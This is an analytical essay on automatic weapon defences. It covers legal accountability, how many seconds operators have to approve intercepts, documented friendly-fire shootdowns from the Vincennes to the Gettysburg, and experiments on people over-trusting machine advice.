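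States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as a forum. A separate process could avoid the CCW's consensus rule, but the main military powers might refuse to join. Until governments agree on new rules, an automatic defence is subject to the general law of war and to whatever its own government requires.

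### Who answers for a mistaken engagement

Suppose a ship's gun in automatic mode shoots down a small civilian aircraft. The gun can't be held responsible. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed a line in the experts' March draft saying that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The ICRC insists that a person always makes the decision to launch an attack and remains accountable for judging whether it is lawful. But several people and organisations contributed to the shot, and each may have a defence.

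The commander who ordered automatic mode is the most obvious person to hold responsible. If the ship was close to an airport and nobody checked for civilian flights, the commander may have failed to take feasible precautions. That failure is not necessarily a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court, for example, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians, and a commander who expected only missiles did not intend that. Courts have differed on whether recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough for a conviction. Commanders can also be liable for crimes they should have prevented their subordinates from committing, but a gun can't commit a crime, so prosecutors would generally have to rely on the commander's own decisions.

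An operator's responsibility depends on what they could have known and done. An operator who saw an airliner approaching for five minutes and left the gun in automatic mode is much more to blame than one who had four seconds and a misleading display. Bode and Watts's warning about officials who cite human error applies here, because the operator is the easiest person to blame. A military court can punish negligence that falls short of a war crime if national law allows it and the armed forces choose to prosecute.

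The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not anyone committed a crime. It may owe compensation if it broke international law. Lawyers dispute whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks the law at all, which makes it easier for governments to pay without admitting fault. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

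The manufacturer may be at fault if the software was defective or the company hid a known weakness, but suing it can be very difficult. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies that helped make the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both, because American law bars suits over the armed forces' combat activities in wartime. Courts in other countries might decide differently.

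If the gun hits a friendly military aircraft instead, the law of war offers even less, because its rules on attacks mainly protect civilians and people who are out of the fight, not a force's own pilots. The case would normally go to a military investigation, and any punishment or compensation would depend on national law and agreements between allies.

In each case, investigators need to know why the weapon fired. Without a record of its settings, its sensor data and the rule that the target met, they may be unable to tell a commander's bad decision from a software fault. Mexico told the September meeting that it had wanted stronger provisions on traceability and accountability. France listed how to put accountability into practice among the subjects the experts still have to work out.

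## Is there too little time for a person to decide?

The Pentagon eases approval for weapons that intercept "time-critical" attacks, and the ICRC wants operators to be able to intervene in time, but neither gives a figure in seconds. The time available depends mainly on distance and speed, so it is fairly easy to estimate. It ranges from a fraction of a second, when someone fires a rocket at a tank from across a street, to more than a minute, when a single subsonic missile approaches a ship.

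### Working out the time budget

The time budget for an engagement is the number of seconds between first detection and the last moment when firing still helps. The time to impact is the distance at first detection divided by the closing speed. The budget equals that time minus the time the interceptor or bullets need to reach the target and the time the target would take to cover the last stretch, where it is too close for a hit to do much good. The system needs some of the budget to form a track and aim, and a person can use the rest.

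A ship's radar can't detect a sea-skimming missile until it comes over the horizon. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, so the radar horizon is a little farther away than the visible one. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, and RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight* gives the resulting formula in feet and nautical miles. In metric units, the distance in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h + √H), where h and H are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, this is about 28 km. With the radar at 30 metres, RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* gives 32 km.

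From 28 km, a missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, takes 92 seconds to reach the ship. At 900 m/s it takes 31 seconds.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the ship needs four seconds to form a track and four more to aim and launch an interceptor. The interceptor averages 600 m/s and has to hit the missile at least 2 km away, so that the wreckage falls short of the ship. A person would then have about 74 seconds to decide whether to fire at the slower missile and about 17 seconds for the faster one.

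A crew that waits until the last moment to fire has no time for a second attempt. If it takes three seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed and four to launch another, the first must be launched earlier, which cuts the 74 seconds to about 59. Against the faster missile, the first interceptor would have to be launched before the missile came over the horizon. A ship attacked at that speed can't wait to see whether its first shot worked, so it has to fire two interceptors close together, whether or not a person has to approve the launch.

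Weather also changes how much time there is to decide. Rottier (2001) writes that the atmosphere can have a critical effect on reaction time against fast, sea-skimming missiles. If the air did not bend the radar waves at all, the horizon in the example would be 24 km away. If it bent them strongly enough to double the Earth's effective radius, the horizon would be 34 km away. The extra 10 km would add 33 seconds against the slower missile and 11 against the faster one.

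All these estimates optimistically assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it comes over the horizon. In *Integrated Electronic Warfare Systems aboard the United States Navy 21st Century Warship*, Andrews, Artelt and colleagues (2009) considered a ship's radar unlikely to detect a sea-skimming missile at long range. They were engineers from US Navy weapons centres, working on a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School. They assumed that the first reliable warning would come when the missile switched on its own radar, about 16 km away. From there, a missile would arrive in 59 seconds at 0.8 times the speed of sound, or 16 seconds at three times the speed of sound. With the same allowances as before, a person would have about 40 seconds to decide in the first case and between two and three seconds in the second.

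Some missiles also speed up on the way. Andrews and colleagues describe a Russian one, the Sizzler, whose front section separates within ten nautical miles of the target and accelerates to three times the speed of sound. If a radar first tracked it at 28 km and 300 m/s, the computer would predict an impact in 92 seconds. The missile would arrive in about 49, before an operator who planned to spend a minute checking had finished.

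Missiles that fly higher come into view sooner. Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, consider a missile that a radar detects at 56 km. If the radar is at 20 metres, the missile is flying at about 80 metres. They allow ten seconds for the system to react and then launch an interceptor that flies at the speed of sound. If the attacking missile flies at the same speed, the two meet 26 km away. If it is three times as fast, they meet 11 km away. If a person takes another 20 seconds to decide, these distances fall to about 23 km and 6 km. When a missile is detected at long range, a slow decision means intercepting it closer to the ship, perhaps without time for a second shot, but doesn't necessarily mean losing the ship.

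### Rockets, mortar shells and drones

Tank crews have the least time. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 300 m/s arrives in a third of a second. Even if a crew member only had to press a button on seeing the flash, the rocket would be about 25 metres from the tank by the time the system began to respond.

Guided anti-tank missiles often come from farther away. One flying at the same speed from 2 km would give the crew almost seven seconds, perhaps enough to stop a shot. But the crew would have little left to decide, because it has to weigh the danger to people nearby before it switches the system on.

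Mortar shells fly more slowly and follow a high arc. Ignoring air resistance, a shell launched at 200 m/s and 60 degrees lands 3.5 km away after 35 seconds. Suppose a radar detects it after five seconds and needs another four to predict where it will land, and the gun opens fire ten seconds before impact. The shell is about 1.6 km away at that point, which is roughly the effective range of a Phalanx. National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun* puts that range at just under 1.5 km. A person has about 16 seconds between the prediction and the gun firing, enough to check that no friendly aircraft is in the line of fire. If the attackers fire a shell every four seconds, the person has only four seconds for each.

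A drone that comes into view at 2 km and flies at 40 m/s takes 50 seconds to arrive. If the system needs four seconds to form a track and the gun has to stop the drone 500 metres out, a person has about 33 seconds to decide. The distance at which the drone appears matters more than its speed here, because hills and buildings can hide a small drone until it is close. If it first appears at 800 metres, the person has about three and a half seconds.

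### How long people take

Laboratory reaction times are a poor guide to how fast an operator can decide, because the people tested know in advance what each signal means, while an operator looking at an unknown track has to work it out. In typical textbook figures, a rested person who is waiting for a light and has only one button to press usually responds in about a quarter of a second. Choosing among several buttons takes perhaps half a second, and somewhat longer as the number of buttons grows.

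ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a policy proposal, cites studies of drivers taking back control from an automated car. In less than about three seconds, drivers can't form even a minimal picture of their surroundings. Their understanding then improves until about seven seconds, after which more time helps less. The drivers were looking at a road, where most things are recognisable at a glance. A radar display shows where an object is and how it moves but not what it looks like, so operators probably need longer.

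ARI uses these studies to argue for a pause of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the shot. It also cites research in which people identified targets less well when position reports were about ten seconds late, and treats about ten seconds as an upper limit. But that research concerns the harm from old information, not the time people need to think. The proposal would exempt active protection systems, counter-mortar guns and other defences against incoming munitions, and commanders could waive the pause. It would therefore not affect the weapons that have the least time to respond, and would mainly affect those that fire at people, boats and aircraft.

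Andrews and colleagues estimated how long naval crews would take to respond, without timing anyone. Their estimates are four seconds to veto a shot the system is about to take, six to approve a single recommendation, 15 to choose from a full list of options, and 30 to do everything by hand. Each estimate has a wide range, and approval, for example, might take from two to 12 seconds.

None of these figures includes the time needed to check an object's identity with an independent source. Calling an aircraft by radio and waiting for a reply, or asking headquarters whether a friendly flight is due, could easily take half a minute. The table compares these times with the time budgets calculated above.

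| Threat | Time to impact | Left for a person | What one operator could do about one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket fired at a tank from 100 m | 0.3 s | None | Nothing |
| Mortar shell from 3.5 km | 35 s | 16 s | Approve the shot and check for friendly aircraft |
| Sea-skimming missile at 900 m/s | 31 s | 17 s | Approve the shot after a brief look at the track |
| Drone seen at 2 km | 50 s | 33 s | Check a camera image, or perhaps make one call |
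| Sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s | 92 s | 74 s | Consult someone else before approving |

An operator therefore has time to press an approval button in every case except the rocket, but can realistically make an independent check only against the slower threats. The lack of time matters less with shells and sea-skimming missiles, because there is little to verify. Drones and slow aircraft are more ambiguous, but they leave more time for checking. The difficult cases are both fast and ambiguous, such as a friendly jet descending steeply towards a missile battery.

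### Eight missiles at once

The time budgets above are for one target. Suppose that eight missiles come over the horizon together at 900 m/s and one operator takes five seconds to decide about each. The operator can decide about only six in the 31 seconds before impact. Tracking, aiming and the interceptor's flight also take time, which leaves the operator 17 seconds, enough for three decisions. If the missiles fly at 300 m/s, the operator has 74 seconds, enough for 14 decisions.

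Attackers can also send missiles one behind another along the same path, which Boord and Hoffman call a stream raid. If the missiles are at least five seconds apart, the operator never falls behind. If they are three seconds apart, the operator falls another two seconds behind with each one. With 17 seconds available for each missile, the operator can deal with seven in time but is late for the eighth.

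However, the operator is not always the slowest part of the defence. Boord and Hoffman point out that a launcher can usually fire only one interceptor at a time, with five seconds between shots in their example. The operator can consider the next target while one interceptor is leaving. An operator who needs five seconds for each decision can approve six launches in 31 seconds. Without the operator, the first interceptor leaves five seconds sooner and the launcher fires seven. If the launcher could fire every two seconds, an automatic system would launch all eight interceptors in 14 seconds, and the operator would be a serious obstacle.

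Close-in guns reach their limit even sooner. A Phalanx opens fire at two nautical miles, a distance that a missile at 900 m/s covers in about four seconds. If each target needs a burst of two or three seconds, a single gun can stop one or two of the eight at best, even in automatic mode. National Security Journal also lists supersonic missiles and salvos among the gun's limitations.

Andrews and colleagues simulated how human delay affects a ship's defences. They modelled an electronic weapon against groups of two, four and seven missiles, with human delays of four to 30 seconds. They aimed for an average response within 12 seconds, or 14 at most. They concluded that a ship could tolerate eight seconds of human delay against the smaller groups, but only a four-second veto against seven missiles.

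Their results provide only weak support for the stricter limit. Against seven missiles, the average response took 11.1 seconds with a four-second delay, 15.1 seconds with a six-second delay, and 13.4 seconds with an eight-second delay, which is within their 14-second maximum. A longer delay should not produce a quicker response, and they called the six-second result an apparent outlier. The model also seems to have applied the delay to all seven missiles at once, since one person spending eight seconds on each would need 56 seconds. It therefore does not test how a single operator would handle a queue. A fuller version of the model included guns and missiles, but their success rate stayed at 70% whatever the delay, so it couldn't test whether slower decisions let more incoming missiles through.

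### Approving groups and stopping exceptions

Operators can save time through group approval, in which the system groups similar tracks, such as eight fast, low objects from the same direction, and the operator approves firing at all of them. If this takes ten seconds instead of 40, it fits within the 17 seconds available. The risk is that the group contains something harmless. If the software has a 1% chance of misclassifying each track, and the errors are independent, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of containing at least one mistake. The operator might have caught it by checking each track separately. Group approval is therefore safer on the open sea than under an airline route.

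Approval by exception puts the operator on the loop. Cowen and Williams (2021) call this "management by exception" in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* They work for Monterey Technologies, which specialises in fitting machines to their users. They prefer "management by consent", which puts the operator in the loop, because it keeps people involved and makes them less likely to trust the machine without checking. They accept that this may not be possible when there is almost no time.

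An operator who only has to stop mistakes can spend all the available time on the doubtful tracks. With eight tracks and 17 seconds, nobody can examine each one properly, but an operator might notice that one is climbing and much slower than the rest, and stop the shot. But an operator who is confused or busy with another screen won't stop a mistaken shot.

A crew can combine the two approaches by allowing automatic fire only at tracks that meet strict conditions and requiring consent for the rest. The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System allows this, according to *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001). Operators enter the conditions for semi-automatic and automatic engagement before an attack, then monitor them as the situation changes. The article opens with an imaginary battle in which officers engage some targets in semi-automatic mode and the last ones in automatic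 mode. Because the scene is based on a planning document, it is evidence of how the designers expected crews to use the system, but not of how well crews would manage under attack.

Grigoraș and Mușat, in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, propose a similar division of work against drones. They write that operators currently have to examine each radar track and activate a weapon against each hostile drone by hand, and that a swarm can get through as a result. They would have a person confirm which drones are hostile and let the machine choose the weapon and fire it. This would save time in the later steps, but a person would still have to identify every drone. If each took five seconds, identifying a dozen would take a minute, almost twice the 33 seconds available in the earlier example. Grigoraș and Mușat expect software to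 speed up identification as well, but they report no trials or timings.

### Ways to buy time

The most effective way to give people more time is to detect the target earlier. Raising the ship's radar from 20 to 80 metres would extend its horizon for a missile flying at 5 metres from 28 to 46 km. That would add 61 seconds at 300 m/s and 20 seconds at 900 m/s. But a ship can carry only a small, light radar that high. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon of about 235 km for the same missile, which would take 13 minutes to fly that far at 300 m/s and more than four minutes at 900 m/s. The radar would still have to be powerful enough to detect a small missile at that distance and distinguish it from the waves below.

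Early warning is also less useful if the ship can't fire at what the aircraft has detected. An interceptor may need a radar to illuminate its target, and the ship's own radar can't do that beyond its horizon. Zinger describes a solution that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory examined in the mid-1970s. The ship would steer its missile towards the area near an American fighter, whose modified radar would illuminate the target so that the missile could home in on the reflection.

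Ships can also share their radar data. A ship 20 km closer to the attack can detect the missile 20 km farther out, which adds 67 seconds of warning at 300 m/s and 22 seconds at 900 m/s. Whitely describes a network that combines several ships' measurements into shared tracks. Andrews and colleagues were sceptical in 2009 because this requires another ship to be in the right place and communications to work. They wrote that networking had so far done little to help ships detect cruise missiles early.

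Missile designers try to reduce this time. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so if a missile reflects a sixteenth as much, a radar can detect it at only half the distance. If the radar in Boord and Hoffman's example could detect the missile only 28 km away instead of 56, raising the radar would not help.

A faster interceptor gives the crew more time without changing the radar. In Boord and Hoffman's first example, an interceptor flying at the speed of sound has to launch ten seconds after detection to meet the missile 26 km away. One three times as fast could launch 50 seconds later and meet it at the same place. The crew could use those 50 seconds to identify the target, or fire at once and keep the time for a second shot.

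Quicker tracking also gives a person more time to decide. Whitely calls reaction time the "critical driver" in defending a ship against the most advanced missiles, but says the key to meeting the timeline is accurate, timely tracking rather than the operator's decision. If a track needs three detections, scanning every second instead of every four saves six seconds, the time Andrews and colleagues allow for a person to approve a shot.

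Better displays can shorten the decision. Cowen and Williams recommend putting the information an operator needs for each task in one place, to avoid searching several screens. They describe an experimental display for ship defence that listed completed, current and upcoming tasks. They give no timings, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. If a display reduced each decision from five seconds to two, one operator could get through eight targets in 16 seconds. Three operators who divided the targets could finish in 15 seconds even at five seconds per decision, provided that each had authority to approve a shot. If they all had to agree on every target, adding people would make the defence slower.

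### What happened in combat

The crew's decision time was not the main problem in several successful attacks on warships. Andrews and colleagues recount how the British destroyer Sheffield detected two Exocet missiles in 1982 only seconds before one hit, killing 20 sailors. A month later, the destroyer Glamorgan's warning systems did not detect an Exocet at all, and an officer saw its exhaust just before impact. In 2006 a missile hit the Israeli corvette Hanit off Lebanon while its missile defences were off, because such an attack had seemed unlikely. With the defences off, neither a faster decision at the console nor automatic mode would have protected the ship.

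More recent evidence comes from the Red Sea. *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024) reports that US destroyers had more than 40 engagements off Yemen between October 2023 and the end of January 2024. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reports that destroyers had intercepted earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more.

Those distances probably left time for a person to approve a shot at one missile. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives the speed of Houthi cruise missiles as around 1,100 km/h, or 306 m/s. An interceptor averaging 900 m/s takes about 14 seconds to fly eight miles, so the ship has to launch it when the missile is about 17 km away. If the missile was skimming the waves and the ship detected it at 28 km, the crew had about 34 seconds before launch. Tracking and aiming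 might take eight of those seconds, leaving 26 for a person to decide. The reports don't say whether anyone approved each shot.

The destroyer Gravely had much less time when its Phalanx brought down a missile on 30 January 2024. At one mile, the missile was five or six seconds away. Nobody could have checked its identity in that time, and even approving a shot would have been difficult unless the operator was already watching that track. If the gun opened fire at its usual two nautical miles, the operator would have had to approve the shot at least 12 seconds before impact. An operator who was ready could do that, but would have little time to hesitate.

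However, a sea-skimming missile that gets within a mile of a ship has probably been above the radar horizon for about 85 seconds. It may have got that close because the ship's radar detected it late, an interceptor missed, or the crew took too long to decide. The official who spoke to Military Times rejected the idea that Houthi attacks had become more sophisticated. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi Missile Got Within a Mile of a U.S. Navy Destroyer* (2024) reports that US Central Command did not specify whether the Gravely was the target. If the missile was heading for another ship, the crew may have had less reason to fire early. The episode is good evidence that a ship needs a last defence that can fire within seconds, but it doesn't show that the crew had too little time from the start.

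## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Crews can make the wrong decision even when they have time to think. In several of the best-documented mistaken engagements, the crew had a minute or more and a person gave the order to fire. Some crews accepted a wrong classification from the machine, some misread correct data from the machine, and some lacked the information to judge. Adding or removing a person would have affected each case differently.

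### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, could check the crew's memories against tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system.

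The tapes recorded an airliner climbing steadily along a civilian air route and sending a civilian transponder code. The crew in the combat information centre thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. Shortly before the launch, the tapes showed the aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots, but operators were reporting that it was descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots.

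The error started with identification friend or foe (IFF). An operator announced that the aircraft had sent a military code that the crew associated with F-14s, but the tapes contain no such reply from the airliner. The code most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had pointed the IFF challenge at the airport and left it there as the airliner flew away. Another sailor looked for the flight in a list of commercial departures and missed it. Somebody said aloud that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged the remark.

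Fogarty concluded that stress had led Vincennes crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) compares them with the Allied gunners who fired on their own transport aircraft at Gela, Sicily, in 1943. The transports arrived just after a German raid, and the gunners "saw what they expected to see". General Ridgway thought responsibility for Gela was too divided to discipline anyone, and the Vincennes inquiry made a similar recommendation.

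The display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its height, so an operator had to read the height from a small panel and compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended putting height on the large screens. Some later analysts suspect that the computer had also reassigned the airliner's original track number to a distant American aircraft that was descending, and that an operator typed in the old number and read out that aircraft's height.

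The captain was in the middle of a gun battle and had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. The captain of the frigate Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft from some miles away, judged that it was not a threat.

Fogarty wrote that if the captain had relied on Aegis alone, he might not have fired. This does not support using automatic mode, though it is sometimes taken as an argument for trusting the machine. Aegis had the correct height and code but had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. An aircraft that flies towards a ship and gives no friendly military reply could well meet the stored rules for a threat, depending on how the crew has set them.

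### Patriot in 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The error began with Patriot's software, which classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery. The jet didn't answer the IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they thought was self-defence.

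The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found several causes. The jet's IFF transponder had probably lost power, which would also have disabled the warning to its crew. The software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so it had a poorer picture of the traffic overhead than it should have had. The battery crew's training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the battery crew had waited, the jet's change of course would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

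The next day the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot radar for an Iraqi one and fired a missile at it, injuring nobody. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer who saw the false track ordered launchers made ready as a precaution. The battery was set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, so it fired as soon as its launchers were ready. If his account is right, the officer gave the order without knowing that it would cause the shot.

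In a January 2005 summary of its review, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, praised Patriot's performance against ballistic missiles but identified three weaknesses. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had worked poorly, as it already had in exercises. Patriot units received too little information from other radars and aircraft in the region. The system was also largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust it. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, which did not happen.

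Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged, and dozens of batteries could detect many of those flights, so even a very rare software error would probably endanger someone. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training, and did not suggest that an extra approval step would be enough.

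### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just taken off from Tehran for Kyiv, and killed all 176 people on board. Iran had launched ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had not closed its airspace.

Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had not realigned the unit with north after it moved a short distance that night. Its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator reported the target, but the message didn't reach the command centre, and he fired without the required approval. A Revolutionary Guards commander had said soon after the disaster that the operator took the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds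 to decide, but the investigators' chronology suggests that roughly a minute passed between detection and the first launch.

The misalignment can't fully explain the mistake, because it rotated the whole picture around the launcher, which changed the direction in which the aircraft seemed to be flying but not its distance, height or speed. A cruise missile on its way to a target doesn't normally climb steadily through several thousand feet, as an airliner does after take-off. A forensic team appointed by Canada, which lost 55 citizens, found no sign that anyone had planned the attack, and blamed Iran's authorities for leaving civilian aircraft within range of nervous air-defence crews. Iran controlled nearly all the evidence, so its account of what the operator saw and heard deserves some caution.

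### The Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships with it. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it fired a missile at each of two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier over the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken both jets for Houthi cruise missiles. The Navy released its heavily redacted, 152-page investigation in December 2025.

Events in the preceding weeks partly explain this. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser reached the Red Sea on 18 December. Its crew took no part in planning the carrier's air strikes on Yemen on the 21st, and the team in its combat information centre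 did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

The ship had two main ways of recognising those aircraft electronically: IFF and Link 16, a data network over which aircraft and ships report their positions. Neither was reliable. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the crew told investigators that the IFF display sometimes showed old replies, left out encrypted ones or failed to match them with the shared radar tracks. Link 16 had deteriorated over several weeks, and Air Force Times reports that it went down altogether for about three hours on the evening of the strikes. It came back a little over two hours before the cruiser fired.

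The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the Americans had expected. Commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to object. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* describes several hours of defence against cruise missiles and drones. A US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said that the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, with more drones reported in the air. The crew was therefore right that cruise missiles were a danger that night.

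Several things then went wrong at about the same time. The defending jets received orders to return to the carrier just as the watch was changing in the cruiser's combat information centre. One of the ship's own helicopters was landing, so the crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar. The radar on the warning aircraft overhead had a fault, and the cruiser's IFF was not working. The new watch did not know the IFF had failed, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The returning jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew concluded they were missiles.

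The cruiser fired at 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time and again about a minute later. The first missile destroyed a jet that had been refuelling other aircraft. Its two crew members had already ejected, and both survived. The second jet's pilot switched on his afterburners, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

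People outside the cruiser realised what was happening almost immediately. At 11:25 the carrier group's staff lawyer noticed friendly markings on what had earlier been labelled an enemy missile. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain, who could have intervened, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. The shots were only about a minute apart, so he would have had to act on the first sign of trouble.

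The investigators put most of the blame on the cruiser's captain. They accepted that he had a poor grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that some of the causes were beyond his control. But they called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", because the information available to him, taken together, weighed against firing. They also found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not challenge the decision forcefully enough. The press accounts mention "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly but don't specify them.

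Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) describes the crew as relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. None of the published accounts suggests that Aegis recommended firing or was in automatic mode. The overreliance was unusual because the crew took the lack of a friendly identification as evidence that an aircraft was not friendly, believing that IFF and Link 16 would have identified it if it were.

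An operator's belief that the IFF system works can strongly affect how they interpret a missing reply. Suppose nine in ten of the aircraft and missiles approaching the ship are friendly, and a working IFF system gets a reply from a friendly aircraft 95% of the time. If a working system gets no reply, the chance that the object is friendly falls from 90% to about 31%. A broken system gets no reply from anything, so the chance stays at 90%. The operator sees the same blank in both cases, and the watch on the Gettysburg interpreted it as though the system worked.

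The Navy's own summary includes almost none of this. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, and doesn't mention equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, which contradicts its own description of the IFF fault. Officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships other than the Gettysburg and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The summary fits Bode and Watts's warning about officials who cite human error.

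Still, the investigators also had a fair argument for blaming the captain. Both systems had been failing for weeks, so they thought he could have understood the faults and allowed for them. If the new watch had known about the faults, an unknown track would have been a reason to call the carrier and ask which aircraft were still out.

It is unclear whether the captain was punished. He left the ship in January 2025, which The Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it held people accountable but won't say whom or how.

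### Three jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake, and many people took this to mean missiles launched from the ground.

Later reports suggested that a pilot was responsible. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, Ryan cites unnamed sources who say a single Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. Neither government has confirmed this. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, an Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, and Kuwaiti forces were on edge.

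According to Central Command, the jets were lost at 11:03 p.m. US Eastern time, just after seven in the morning in Kuwait. So a trained pilot may have fired at three friendly jets in daylight. Nobody has shown that automation played a part, though a radar or a controller on the ground could have misled the pilot. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire. The listing does not explain what caused the friendly fire, and no final findings are known to have been published.

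If the reports are right, the Kuwait case shows that fear of attack and poor coordination can lead to a mistaken engagement even without an automatic air defence system. It would therefore be wrong to attribute every operator error in the other cases to the automatic system.

### What experiments have found

Accident inquiries can't establish how often people follow a machine's bad advice, but experimenters can supply the bad advice themselves and count.

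*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments in which more than 500 people played the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say from memory which kind one of them was and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their choice in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve.

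The participants were not soldiers, and the task was deliberately hard, with the images gone before they had to answer, so they had some reason to consider a second opinion when they were unsure. But they had no evidence that the robot was good at the task, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had been told that their system was good.

An older experiment comes closer to what happened on the Gettysburg. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. All of them could see the same gauges, and half also had a computer that usually alerted them when a gauge needed attention. When a gauge needed attention but the computer gave no alert, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. The students with the computer had apparently taken the lack of an alert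 to mean that nothing was wrong.

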